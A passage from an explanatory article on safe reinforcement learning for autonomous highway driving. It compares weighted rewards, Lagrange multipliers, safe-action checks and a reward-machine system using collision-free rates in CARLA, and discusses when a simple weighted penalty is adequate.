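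The method hardly helped in denser traffic, where every version crashed in more than 80% of episodes. Choosing cautiously depends on predicting what could go wrong, and a network trained in lighter traffic may predict badly in dense traffic. The fraction of outcomes is another number to tune, and a smaller fraction did not always lead to fewer collisions.

### Comparing the methods

*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, June 2026) compared several of these approaches in CARLA. One car used DQN with a reward that weighted speed against collisions, another used a Lagrange multiplier, and a third checked its actions in order of estimated value until it found a safe one. The paper's own system combined safety checks with a reward machine, a finite-state machine that sets the reward. The table gives the share of test episodes without a collision.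 In the hostile settings, nearby vehicles sometimes forced their way into the car's lane.

| Task | Weighted reward | Lagrange multiplier | Safe-action check | Combined system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane road | 8.6% | 96.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Merging | 97.3% | 57.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Exiting | 62.1% | 40.0% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Two-lane road, hostile | 5.0% | 37.9% | 38.0% | 92.9% |
| Merging, hostile | 62.0% | 48.7% | 89.7% | 95.4% |
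| Exiting, hostile | 27.5% | 64.2% | 66.6% | 92.7% |

The multiplier was far better than the weighted reward on the ordinary two-lane road but worse in ordinary merging and exiting. This fits the concern about unstable multipliers, although a different crash limit or step size might have changed the result. The safe-action check did well in ordinary traffic but fell to 38% on the hostile two-lane road. An action that is safe when the car chooses it can become dangerous a moment later if another vehicle cuts in.

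A car could avoid collisions and still fail to complete the task. With either the weighted reward or the multiplier, it never reached the exit ramp in ordinary traffic. It reached the ramp in 42.3% of episodes with the safe-action check and in 80.2% with the combined system.

The reward machine has four states, for safe and unsafe driving within a lane and during a lane change. The car's reward is its speed divided by a target speed in the safe states, and zero in the unsafe states. If the car is stuck behind a slower vehicle and a safety distance is violated, the target drops to that vehicle's speed, so the car has less to gain from risky overtaking.

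However, the reward machine contributed only a small part of the combined system's safety. On the hostile two-lane road, removing it reduced the collision-free share from 92.9% to 87.1%. The system also has eleven networks, each trained for a different selection of actions, so that another can take over when the check rejects an action. With only one network, the share fell to 38.8%. Without these other parts, the reward machine improved on the weighted reward, but its safety still depended on traffic density.

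These results are weaker evidence about weighted rewards in general, because the comparison includes only one, and its collision-free rate of 8.6% suggests that its penalty was too small or that training failed. Yan and colleagues also don't report how much the results varied between training runs. The traffic moved at 5 to 6 m/s and the car could drive no faster than 10 m/s (36 km/h), so the rates may not hold at highway speeds.

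### When a weighted sum is enough

A weighted sum remains a reasonable first choice. It needs no second network, multiplier or safety model, and anyone can calculate from the weights how much risk they make worthwhile. If the weights are positive and training finds the best policy, no other policy can do better on one goal without doing worse on another. *Gradient Based Biobjective Shape Optimization to Improve Reliability and Cost* (2019), which applies the method to ceramic parts, acknowledges that the method can miss good compromises but finds it well suited to efficiently producing a rough picture of the Pareto front.

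Missing compromises may also be rare in practice. *An efficient method for multiobjective optimal control* (2009) mentions earlier researchers who reported that inward bends in the front caused no trouble in their experiments, but it casts doubt on this and shows such bends in a published test problem. In driving, a front may bend inwards when a half-finished manoeuvre is worse than either alternative. For example, overtaking briskly and staying behind can both be sensible, while hesitating beside a truck is slow and dangerous.

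A designer can test for jumps by training at several neighbouring penalties, with several seeds for each, and plotting the crash rate against the average speed. A reward-conditioned policy reduces the training this requires. If small changes in the penalty produce small changes in driving, a more complicated method would add little control over the trade-off. If the crash rate jumps from 10% to zero between two penalties, the designer should try values in between before changing the method, since the front may simply be steep there. If the gap remains however finely the designer divides the range, there is good reason to use a crash limit or a budget.
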